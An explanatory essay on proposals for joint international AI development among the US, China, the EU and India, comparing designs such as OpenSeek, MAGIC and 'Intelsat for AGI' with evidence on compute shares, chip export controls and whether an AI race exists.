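# Combining American, Chinese, European and Indian AI research: the proposals, the arguments and the evidence on decoupling

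## What pooling, coordination and decoupling mean

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable AI models, and the American and Chinese governments treat each other as rivals. Some researchers and policy writers propose that the United States, China, the European Union and India, or some group of them, combine computing power and researchers in a common project. The main argument is about safety. A developer who fears that a rival might get ahead has a reason to cut its safety work short, a pressure known as a race dynamic, and partners in one project would have less to fear from each other. Since 2022, policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese firms can buy, and China has drafted export restrictions of its own.

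Writers on the subject use its main terms loosely, so this section defines them. *Pooling* means putting computing power, researchers or both from several countries into one project under shared control. *Coordinated development* is broader and covers any arrangement in which states shape AI development together, from shared safety research to a joint organisation that builds models. *Decoupling* means deliberately reducing flows of chips, knowledge, people, models and money between rival countries.

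### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). They add that all three require skilled people. Developers first decide how large the neural network will be, what data it will learn from and how many times it will go through that data. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, through a vast amount of arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips. This uses more compute than any other part of development. Further rounds of training on human feedback usually follow. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also requires compute.

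Chips are much easier to withhold than data, algorithms or finished models, which can be copied easily. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and change it. Chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to ship, and very few firms can make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Because chips can be withheld, a joint project could ration its members' compute, and a government can shut a rival out. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments can steer AI through compute more easily than through data or algorithms. They list a joint international "megaproject" as one way to do this, but also warn that controls on compute give the countries subject to them an incentive to decouple.

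### Who has the compute

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of world AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In counts of large AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the same American and Chinese shares for March 2025, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports them for May.

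Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer count from October 2026, uses customs records and production data. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports on the same analysis. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because its data centres depend more on weaker chips. The older figure of 15% for China counts clusters that researchers could identify, while the newer figure of 10% counts chips, so the two don't show that China's share fell.

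Figures for Chinese compute are uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems. AI compute is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip that the American firm Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total.

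The best available figure for India covers a public pool of chips, not the whole country. In February 2026 the Indian government's press office said the pool had more than 38,000 high-end GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work), which users can rent at a subsidised ₹65 an hour (PIB, 2026). The same month, a minister announced 20,000 more, which would bring the total above 58,000 (Odisha TV, *India to add 20,000 GPUs*, 2026). Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If each Indian GPU counts as one H100, the enlarged pool would be about a third of one percent of that.

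Private construction could change that quickly. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt site at Jamnagar, owned by the conglomerate Reliance and due in 2027. Its estimated capacity is 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly twenty times the public pool. But Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026) finds that India is building compute faster than it can use it, and that much of the country's existing capacity sits idle even at subsidised rates.

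All these shares describe where machines are or where chips went, which is a poor guide to what a government could contribute to a joint project. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that a machine's location doesn't determine who owns it or who may use it, since many owners rent out capacity through the cloud. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government could not simply pledge that compute to a partner; it would have to buy it, rent it or compel its owners to provide it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find the same mismatch between where firms are based and where activities take place further up the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in that chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland.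 Vietnam's firms hold one position, while four are on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity establishes government control.

Researchers are more widely spread across countries than chips are. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. A French scientist at a Californian company would be among the 87, so the figure measures how many leading researchers have a tie to a third country, not how many would move there.

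### The steps of coordinated development

Coordination can be shallow or deep. The table orders its forms by how much of the work of AI development the partners do together.

| Step | What the partners contribute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Facts they choose to disclose | An international register of AI chips |
| Joint safety research | Researchers' time, test methods | Common tests for whether a model helps people build weapons |
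| Common rules | Part of their freedom to act | A cap on the compute behind any one model |
| Shared compute for science | Machine time for agreed purposes | Joint monitoring of the climate |
| Joint project | Compute, staff and control over the weights | An international organisation that trains frontier models |

Depth in this sense is different from political difficulty. A strict cap on training would be politically far harder for the American or Chinese government than providing a few thousand chips for climate scientists, although the cap sits higher in the table. Common rules also depend on *verification*, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement, whereas a government that shares machine time can see for itself what runs on its machines. A joint project needs verification too, and it is harder there because a member might run a secret national project alongside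 the common one.

Much of the discussion of a "CERN for AI" mixes up the last two rows. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where many states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground* cites CERN and the Human Genome Project as examples of the scale that joint AI research needs. The paper grew out of a forum of officials from seven governments, including the United States, the EU and Japan but neither China nor India. It recommended shared science projects, namely AI for climate monitoring and techniques that let several parties analyse data without exposing the data. Abecassis and colleagues also cite CERN, but they mean a partnership that trains frontier models. The distinction matters because the two kinds of project face different objections.

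Some real arrangements are hard to classify. A shared benchmark, for example, is a set of tasks and a scoring method that developers in several countries use to test their models. It is an exchange of information if each side only publishes its scores, joint safety research if their scientists write the tests together, and a common rule if governments forbid the release of models that fail. None of these involves transferring chips. A shared benchmark does not necessarily improve safety, because developers train their models to do well on popular tests. A shared test of coding or scientific skill may therefore speed up the race that coordination was meant to slow.

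A scientific supercomputer open to researchers of every nationality is usually shared compute for science. But if one government owns it and decides who gets time, foreigners have access without any pooling, because control is not shared. Size and permitted use also matter. India's entire enlarged public pool would have about a tenth as many chips as the 550,000 that Epoch AI lists as planned for Colossus 2, a single site in Memphis. A shared machine of that larger size, with no limit on what its users may train, would have most of what a joint project needs except a common decision to build a frontier model.

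The third awkward case is an academic conference that admits papers from institutions under another country's sanctions. Participants exchange information, so the conference belongs at the shallow end of the table. It may not belong in the table at all, because a scholarly society runs it and no states have made an agreement with each other. It is better described as a place where decoupling has not happened. Sanctions law may still apply to the organisers, who have to work out whether reviewing a paper or registering an author counts as a forbidden service.

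### The instruments of decoupling

Governments separate their AI systems through particular legal tools, and each acts on a different flow.

**Chip export controls** restrict hardware exports. The United States has tightened them in stages since October 2022, with some reversals. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A rule of 15 January 2026 loosened the controls on China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials now judge applications to sell certain chips there, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters must meet conditions, including sufficient supply in the United States and testing by an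 American third party.

Chinese companies could also get round the controls by renting American chips in a data centre in a third country. On 31 May, BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered firm. The guidance left open the case of a Chinese firm renting chips that someone else owns. The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with that case. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to prevent firms from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

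According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whoever ships or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them, far fewer than a frontier cluster contains. Linked data centres count together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites. A later change of customer can also trigger the requirement for chips that left the United States lawfully.

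The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered buyers. It is in force as an interim rule, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already rented chips to Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The same document formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, and so drops a control on finished models.

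**Research-security and visa rules** restrict the movement of people and knowledge. Research security means screening or limiting foreign collaboration to protect sensitive knowledge, and it can include conditions on grants, checks on partners or refusals of entry. The best-known American measure is a proclamation Donald Trump signed in May 2020, which denied student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to bodies that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The Biden administration kept it.

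**Bans on foreign models in government systems** restrict the use of finished products. In February 2025 Australia ordered its agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government systems and devices. Such an order is simple to apply to an app but harder to apply to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, because a contractor can build the model into software with a different name.

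**China's draft export controls** cover technology leaving China. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that two ministries published a revised catalogue on 16 October 2026 with 40 new entries, 23 of them on AI. Across all fields, the draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26. The prohibitions include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), officials describe the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. Although the catalogue is still a draft, exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies,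 Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft distinguishes transferring a technology from giving foreigners access to it as a service, and leaves some services outside the controls on large models. It largely leaves remote access unrestricted, unlike the American rule of November, which closes it.

### Why "pool or decouple" is a false choice

Decoupling is the opposite of ordinary exchange, in which firms sell each other chips, students move between countries and scientists publish. Less decoupling need not mean more pooling, although people often present the policy question as a choice between the two. The United States and China had a great deal of ordinary exchange before 2022 but pooled nothing at the frontier. Countries that trade very little technology can also agree on common rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

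A government can also pool with one partner to separate from another. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) propose that democracies build AI infrastructure together to pull ahead of their rivals. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI capacity other than the United States and China, partly to make the members less dependent on both. Neither proposal would end a race between the United States and China, so the safety argument for pooling does not automatically apply to them.

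Even toward China, its main rival, the United States has loosened some restrictions while tightening others. It made selling H200s to China easier in January 2026 and renting chips to Chinese firms harder in November. The November rule took effect during a thaw between the two presidents, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts doubted the goodwill would survive the new curbs. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two options for Washington, bargaining with China over technology or enforcing the controls strictly, but treats a middle course as more likely than either.

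## The main proposals for joint AI development

Seven published proposals would have several countries build advanced models together. Researchers and policy writers wrote them, and none is a government's official position. By contrast, bargaining with China over chips and enforcing the controls against it both leave American and Chinese developers in separate organisations. The proposals differ on which countries belong, what the members pool, whether anyone may still develop frontier models outside the project, who holds the weights, and who gets the results.

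Whether development outside the project is allowed affects most of the other questions. If competitors are banned, the project can move slowly because nobody is allowed to overtake it. Without a ban, a project meant to end a race has to stay ahead of every other developer, which takes far more compute and better staff.

### Designs that include rivals or could admit them

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a laboratory that the United States and China would set up and run together. It would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of one top lab from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek (hence the name "OpenSeek"). Both governments would channel their AI investment into it so that it could offer the highest pay and quickly build the world's largest stock of compute.

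Goldstein and Salib first consider a simpler arrangement than a joint lab, in which each country promises to give the other its best model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the country that was behind could catch up at once. But a country could hand over an inferior model and keep its best one. They therefore propose making the joint lab the best in the world. As long as it stays the best, each government knows that the other has nothing better. Goldstein and Salib argue that this would make war and careless development less likely.

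These proposals don't ask for a ban on work elsewhere, so they depend on the joint lab having a lead, which it might not have. OpenSeek would absorb one American and one Chinese company, while others, including Google and Anthropic, could continue their own work. Public funding would not necessarily exceed theirs, since five private American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The arrangement could fail even if everyone complied with it, because one of these companies could overtake the joint lab and again give the United States a better model than China.

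The lab would make two versions of one base model by fine-tuning, a further round of training that adjusts a model's behaviour. Each version would suit one country's politics and values. The two governments would also split inference compute about equally, because a model is of little use to a country without the chips to run it. Goldstein and Salib don't specify whether they mean the lab's own chips or all the chips in both countries. Only the second would give the two sides equal capacity, and it would require the United States to give up far more than China. They also don't say who would hold the weights. If each country ran its version on its own chips, each would presumably need a copy, and could then continue training it without the other country.

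*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one institution the sole right to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. To protect the consortium's lead, its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about twenty times as much, so the limit would have ruled out new models of a size already on the market. MAGIC itself would start at about that level and move on to more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe, pausing if it could not.

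Cloud companies would enforce the limit at first, since they already track large jobs on their machines. Later, the members would trace chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. A plan for worldwide pooling would therefore rely on export controls, the main instrument of decoupling.

Any state could sign MAGIC's moratorium and share in the benefits, but only researchers who passed a strict selection would work on the models. Their laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with no internet connection. Staff would work in compartmentalized teams and could go to prison for leaking. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten labs, which would allow more variety in research but be harder to secure.

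Members would first receive scientific findings, such as new medical treatments, because sharing these with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems might follow if MAGIC judged them safe. The weights would stay inside the facility at least until then. Hausenloy and colleagues mention that member states might later deploy such systems, but leave open whether each would receive a copy.

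The proposal names the United States and China as possible champions of the project, with an early promise that every other country may join. It openly sets aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible. This is a large gap, because the two countries whose support the moratorium most needs would also lose the most from it.

A third design starts small and adds members as it goes. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a civilian "CERN for AI" that both companies and countries could join. Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, divides the work into four steps:

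1. The members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They work together on safety research and agree on a plan for developing more capable models.
3. They combine compute, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the results around the world, mostly as distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

Security comes first because thieves could take everything at once if the members combined their best methods before securing their buildings and machines. Brundage also wants commitments to grow in small stages. One company might put in 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could sign contracts that bind them only once enough others have signed, so nobody takes a large risk alone.

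Brundage hopes that all countries will eventually join, but wants the United States to lead from the beginning. The other early members would be the rest of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, with some kind of partnership with the EU. Brundage thinks the project cannot put off the question of China for long, and sees a serious possibility that China would take part if the first step went well and outsiders could see how it worked. This may be optimistic, because China would be joining an organisation built by the United States and its intelligence allies. American security agencies would also probably test the project's security, and Brundage concedes that their involvement could make the project look like part of the American government.

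The plan includes no ban at the start, and Brundage leaves open whether one would come later. Without one, the project would rely on its lead in compute and talent. The weights would stay in the secure data centres, and removing them would require a series of decisions that many people would see. Users elsewhere would get remote access, sealed data centres with weaker models inside, or in some cases open weights. Brundage is least sure about military use. The project's definition excludes it, but Brundage also considers letting members do defensive work.

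### Intelsat for AGI and its voting rule

The other four designs start from a single group of friendly countries. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most precise of them in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, an organisation through which many countries jointly owned a satellite network, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI".

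MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founding countries. Five are the Five Eyes countries, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to chip production. Other governments and very large companies could buy shares later, and the draft treaty invites China, the EU and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei") to do so. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the US would refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later.

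The members would pool money and chips, and pay one or more existing AI companies to do the work. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would put the project far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

In MacAskill's summary, the members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty would let a member train a model above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the project approves and can verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Countries outside the project are "in good standing" if they stay below the limit and don't attack members. They would receive a share of the profits, the right to buy remote access to some models, and a promise that the project won't use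 AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose AI-related trade with the members.

The project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the nine founding countries, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could read them. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. Here, that would mean hiding the decryption key in a polynomial curve of degree five and giving each founder one point on the curve. Any six points would reveal the key, but five would reveal nothing about it. Six of the other eight founders could therefore unlock the weights without the United States. But the method protects only stored weights. They have to be decrypted to run the model, and half the chips would be in the United States. MacAskill also proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres.

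He doubts that the United States would accept them. He mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, in the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same text. He has also grown more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will produce AI that does what people want.

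MacAskill's proposal allocates votes by equity. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, countries in good standing get 10%, and later investors get 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

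If every share carries a vote, the United States can pass any ordinary decision alone. For a major decision, it needs another 14.7 points to reach two thirds, and the support of at least five other founders. If all eight support it, the coalition has 67%, a third of a point more than it needs. If one founder with an average share of 1.9% refuses, the coalition drops to 65.1% and needs another 1.5 points from the investors or the countries in good standing. If only five founders with average shares support it, the United States needs 5.3 points from those two groups.

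The United States can also block any decision, since everybody else together has 48%. Any four other founders can block a major decision by headcount, however few shares they own. Later investors and countries in good standing together have 33%, just too little to block a major decision on their own. So even if China bought every share on offer, it could not stop a major decision that all nine founders supported.

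Some shares would carry no vote, because companies may buy from the investors' 23% and MacAskill gives votes only to countries. He does not say whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. A country needs more than 1% of the investment to sit on the governing board, and most would get far less than that from the reserved block. If every country qualified, India, with a little under 18% of the world's population, would receive about 0.9% of the equity without investing anything. Investors would buy their shares in stages, so nobody would own them at the start.

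What happens next depends on how the project counts. MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, which suggests that the total stays at 100 whoever holds the shares. Silent shares would then act like votes against, and the United States would have to find its 14.7 points among fewer voters. If the project counts only shares that carry votes, the American position becomes much stronger:

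| Shares that carry votes | Voting equity | US share of votes | Points the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except those of countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except half of the later investors' shares | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Only those of founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only those of founders | 67 | 77.6% | None |

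Once 22 points of equity carry no vote, the United States' 52 points make up two thirds of the remaining 78, so it reaches the threshold alone. On this way of counting, it would meet the threshold on the first day, before later investors had bought any equity. The founders' headcount would then be the only check on it in a major vote.

The draft treaty omits the headcount rule. It requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, and it doesn't mention the kill switches or the split weights. Because amendments count as major decisions, the United States could rewrite the rules by itself in the last two cases in the table. MacAskill warns that many of his specifics are probably wrong, and the omission may be a drafting error. Still, the headcount rule matters more to the other founders than their 15% does.

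### Allied, middle-power and European designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership between the United States and its democratic allies. The likely members include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan. Belfield wants the partnership to include Taiwan's chip factories, while MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in deference to China.

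Belfield considers several voting systems, including consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution. Any of them could lead to deadlock or to the United States being outvoted, so Belfield thinks the American government would more likely make the decisions itself and notify or consult the others. Allies could object and, ultimately, leave. For everyday decisions, this differs little from MacAskill's scheme, in which the United States' 52% of the votes is enough.

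Belfield's proposal relies on the supply of chips rather than a formal ban. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and train a frontier model on them. When a newer generation arrived, it would sell or transfer the old chips to licensed companies and agencies. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest products only to the partnership. Private companies could then train whatever they liked, but always on older hardware, which in practice might not differ much from a ban.

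The chips would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Users in member countries could use the finished model remotely, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access to it. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations under supervision. Inspectors would have to make sure that the licensees didn't copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model.

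Belfield excludes China because its membership would create an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft. The partnership could still tell China when a large training run was about to start, or share edited results of safety tests. Belfield also ranks an allied project against a private one and a purely American one. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. Belfield doesn't rank a project that includes China, so the ranking can't show that an allied project would be better than a joint one.

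The middle-power blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues leaves out both the United States and China. They want "bridge powers" to combine compute, researchers and data in a few core facilities, with other sites linked to them. They define the members by capacity and don't list them. One of the 29 authors, K. VijayRaghavan, is a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, but his authorship does not commit India to the plan.

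The blueprint's main argument for pooling is cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading compute cluster, which cost about $3 billion in 2025, will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, and a single leading training run $6.6 billion. They count on five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each. They acknowledge that American companies would supply most of those chips. Washington could therefore hold the project back by blocking the sales.

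The partnership would not restrict anybody else. It would not need to lead the field, since its members mainly want models that no foreign government can take away from them. Abecassis and colleagues would let the founding members decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) proposes a project limited to the EU at first. It estimates the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, including €13 billion for chips, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €5 billion for connecting the chips and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. The rest would go on energy and other running costs. The money would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, which contain two AI chips each, or 400,000 chips in total. That number was meant to match the leading private companies by 2026, but it is now too low, since the plans for Colossus 2 in Memphis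 alone call for more chips.

The institute would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, all aimed at AI that people can trust. Its proponents don't expect it to beat American companies at their own methods. If other developers kept releasing frontier models with open weights, the institute would build on those instead of training everything from scratch.

Most of the institute's research would be open, with light security. Models with dangerous abilities would go into a second tier with much stricter protection, where the institute would keep the weights. Participating governments would share the income through shareholdings that somewhat favour smaller countries but still reward larger investments. Like-minded countries outside the EU could join later. Entry to the open tier would be easy, but to enter the second they would have to meet strict security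 standards and perhaps conditions on the rule of law and civil freedoms.

### How the seven designs compare

| Design | Who belongs | What members pool | Development outside | Who holds the weights | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib: OpenSeek | US and China | Two top labs, state funding, inference compute | Allowed | Unspecified | Both countries, one version each |
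| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Any state that signs; US and China as possible champions | Researchers, funding, advanced compute | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | The central facility, at least at first | All signatories, equitably |
| Brundage: civilian CERN for AI | US and allies first, all countries eventually | Security work, safety research, then compute and methods | No ban at first | Secure project data centres | The world, mostly through weaker models |
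| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others may buy shares | Money, chips | Needs approval above 10²⁷ operations | Nine founders, in encrypted parts | Shareholders; smaller benefits for countries in good standing |
| Belfield: allied partnership | US, democratic allies, companies | Money, chips, talent, energy | Allowed, but with older chips | The US-based project, perhaps licensed bodies abroad | Members, with the US first |
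| Abecassis and colleagues: bridge powers | Capable countries except the US and China | Compute, researchers, data | Allowed | Founders decide | Members, on terms the founders set |
| Juijn and colleagues: CERN for AI | EU, later like-minded countries | Money, compute, researchers | Allowed | The institute, with some open releases | Member governments and businesses |

OpenSeek is the only proposal that definitely makes China a founder. MAGIC could also do so, if the United States and China chose to start it together. Brundage would bring China in later if possible, and MacAskill would let China buy shares in an organisation that others had already designed. The other three proposals leave China out.

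None of the seven proposals names the United States, China, the EU and India together as members. MacAskill's comes closest, with the United States as a founder and invitations to China and the EU. India could join MAGIC or Brundage's project, which are open to every country in principle, and it might qualify as a bridge power. However, no design gives it a specific role. A plan to combine all four powers' research would therefore need a new design, or a version of MAGIC that answers the political question the original proposal set aside.

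### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

The label "CERN for AI" covers projects with almost nothing in common except shared cost. Brundage uses it for a worldwide project, initially led by the United States, that would become the leading AI developer. Juijn and colleagues mean a European institute that would make Europe less dependent on American companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN when she proposed a European AI research council. The Brookings forum had shared scientific projects in mind. Other writers mean a laboratory that works only on safety.

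Writers also cite CERN in support of quite different claims. Hausenloy and colleagues present it as an institution that controls a technology by keeping the machines in one place. Belfield focuses more on its finances, since its members paid for a series of ever larger machines and could decide each time whether to continue. Brundage sees it as a way to concentrate equipment while many countries keep a say in its use. He lists so many open questions about the CERN label, including how many countries would take part and whether the project would replace private developers, that he isn't sure he wants to keep using it.

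Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had long hoped the world's best scientists would take the last steps together as AGI came near, in something like an international CERN. His support matters because he runs one of the companies that such a project would have to absorb or overtake. But his hope is compatible with very different memberships, including some that exclude China.

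### Plan A: joint limits without a joint lab

The best-known recent plan for cooperation between the United States and China is "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI development. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. It calls for the two governments to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040, but not to build AI together. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance slowly and safely.

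Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a contributor to the plan, describes how the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training their own models there. The two governments would set a common ceiling on the models' capabilities and raise it together. They would hold it for about ten years at the level of the most gifted humans, while AI systems of that level helped with safety research. Other countries would have little say, but would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

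Plan A therefore belongs with the proposals for common rules, but it would also pool some knowledge. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a regime of "Total Research Transparency", in which frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and competitors would read each other's work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the weights. Goldstein and Salib instead want the two countries to exchange ideas by putting their researchers in the same building.

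The agreement also requires less trust in a shared institution. If it collapsed, each country would still have its own companies, chips and models. With OpenSeek, the two governments would have to divide a laboratory after a collapse, when its staff all knew the same secrets, and whichever country housed most of the machines would have the advantage.

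## The argument that pooling would end the race

Two rival governments would set up something as awkward as a joint lab only if they thought the alternative was worse. Goldstein and Salib, who propose the US-Chinese lab OpenSeek, think that it is. Their case has five steps:

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI.
2. Racing makes each side take less care over safety.
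3. Racing also raises the risk of war, because a country that is falling behind may strike first.
4. If both countries always have the best model, neither gains much by winning.
5. A joint project that gives both of them the best model therefore makes everyone safer.

Someone can accept that racing is dangerous and still doubt that a joint lab would stop it.

### Whether there is a race

American officials talk as if there is an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, the American and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a strategic necessity, and both countries' leading companies are racing to AGI. There is some evidence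 of a race from China too. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) answer in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that only Washington is promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. They say China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the government does and gain from competitive policies. Washington has not consistently acted on the story either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

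Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and deny that anyone is racing to AGI yet. They say a country is racing when it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to get AGI before others do. In 2025 they saw little of what they would expect in such a race: governments spending heavily on frontier models, researchers no longer moving between rival labs and countries, and developers keeping their weights secret.

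The two papers share two authors and both rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's research, so they don't count as independent evidence. Some of their evidence is also out of date. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues could still write that secrecy and technology controls fell short of those in the nuclear arms race. China's draft export controls of that month and the American rule on rented chips in November are what one would expect to see early in a race to superintelligence, though they don't prove that either government is in one.

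The race between companies is easier to establish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write that one obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. American companies would put that pressure on one another even if China had no AI industry, so merging OpenAI with DeepSeek would leave much of it in place.

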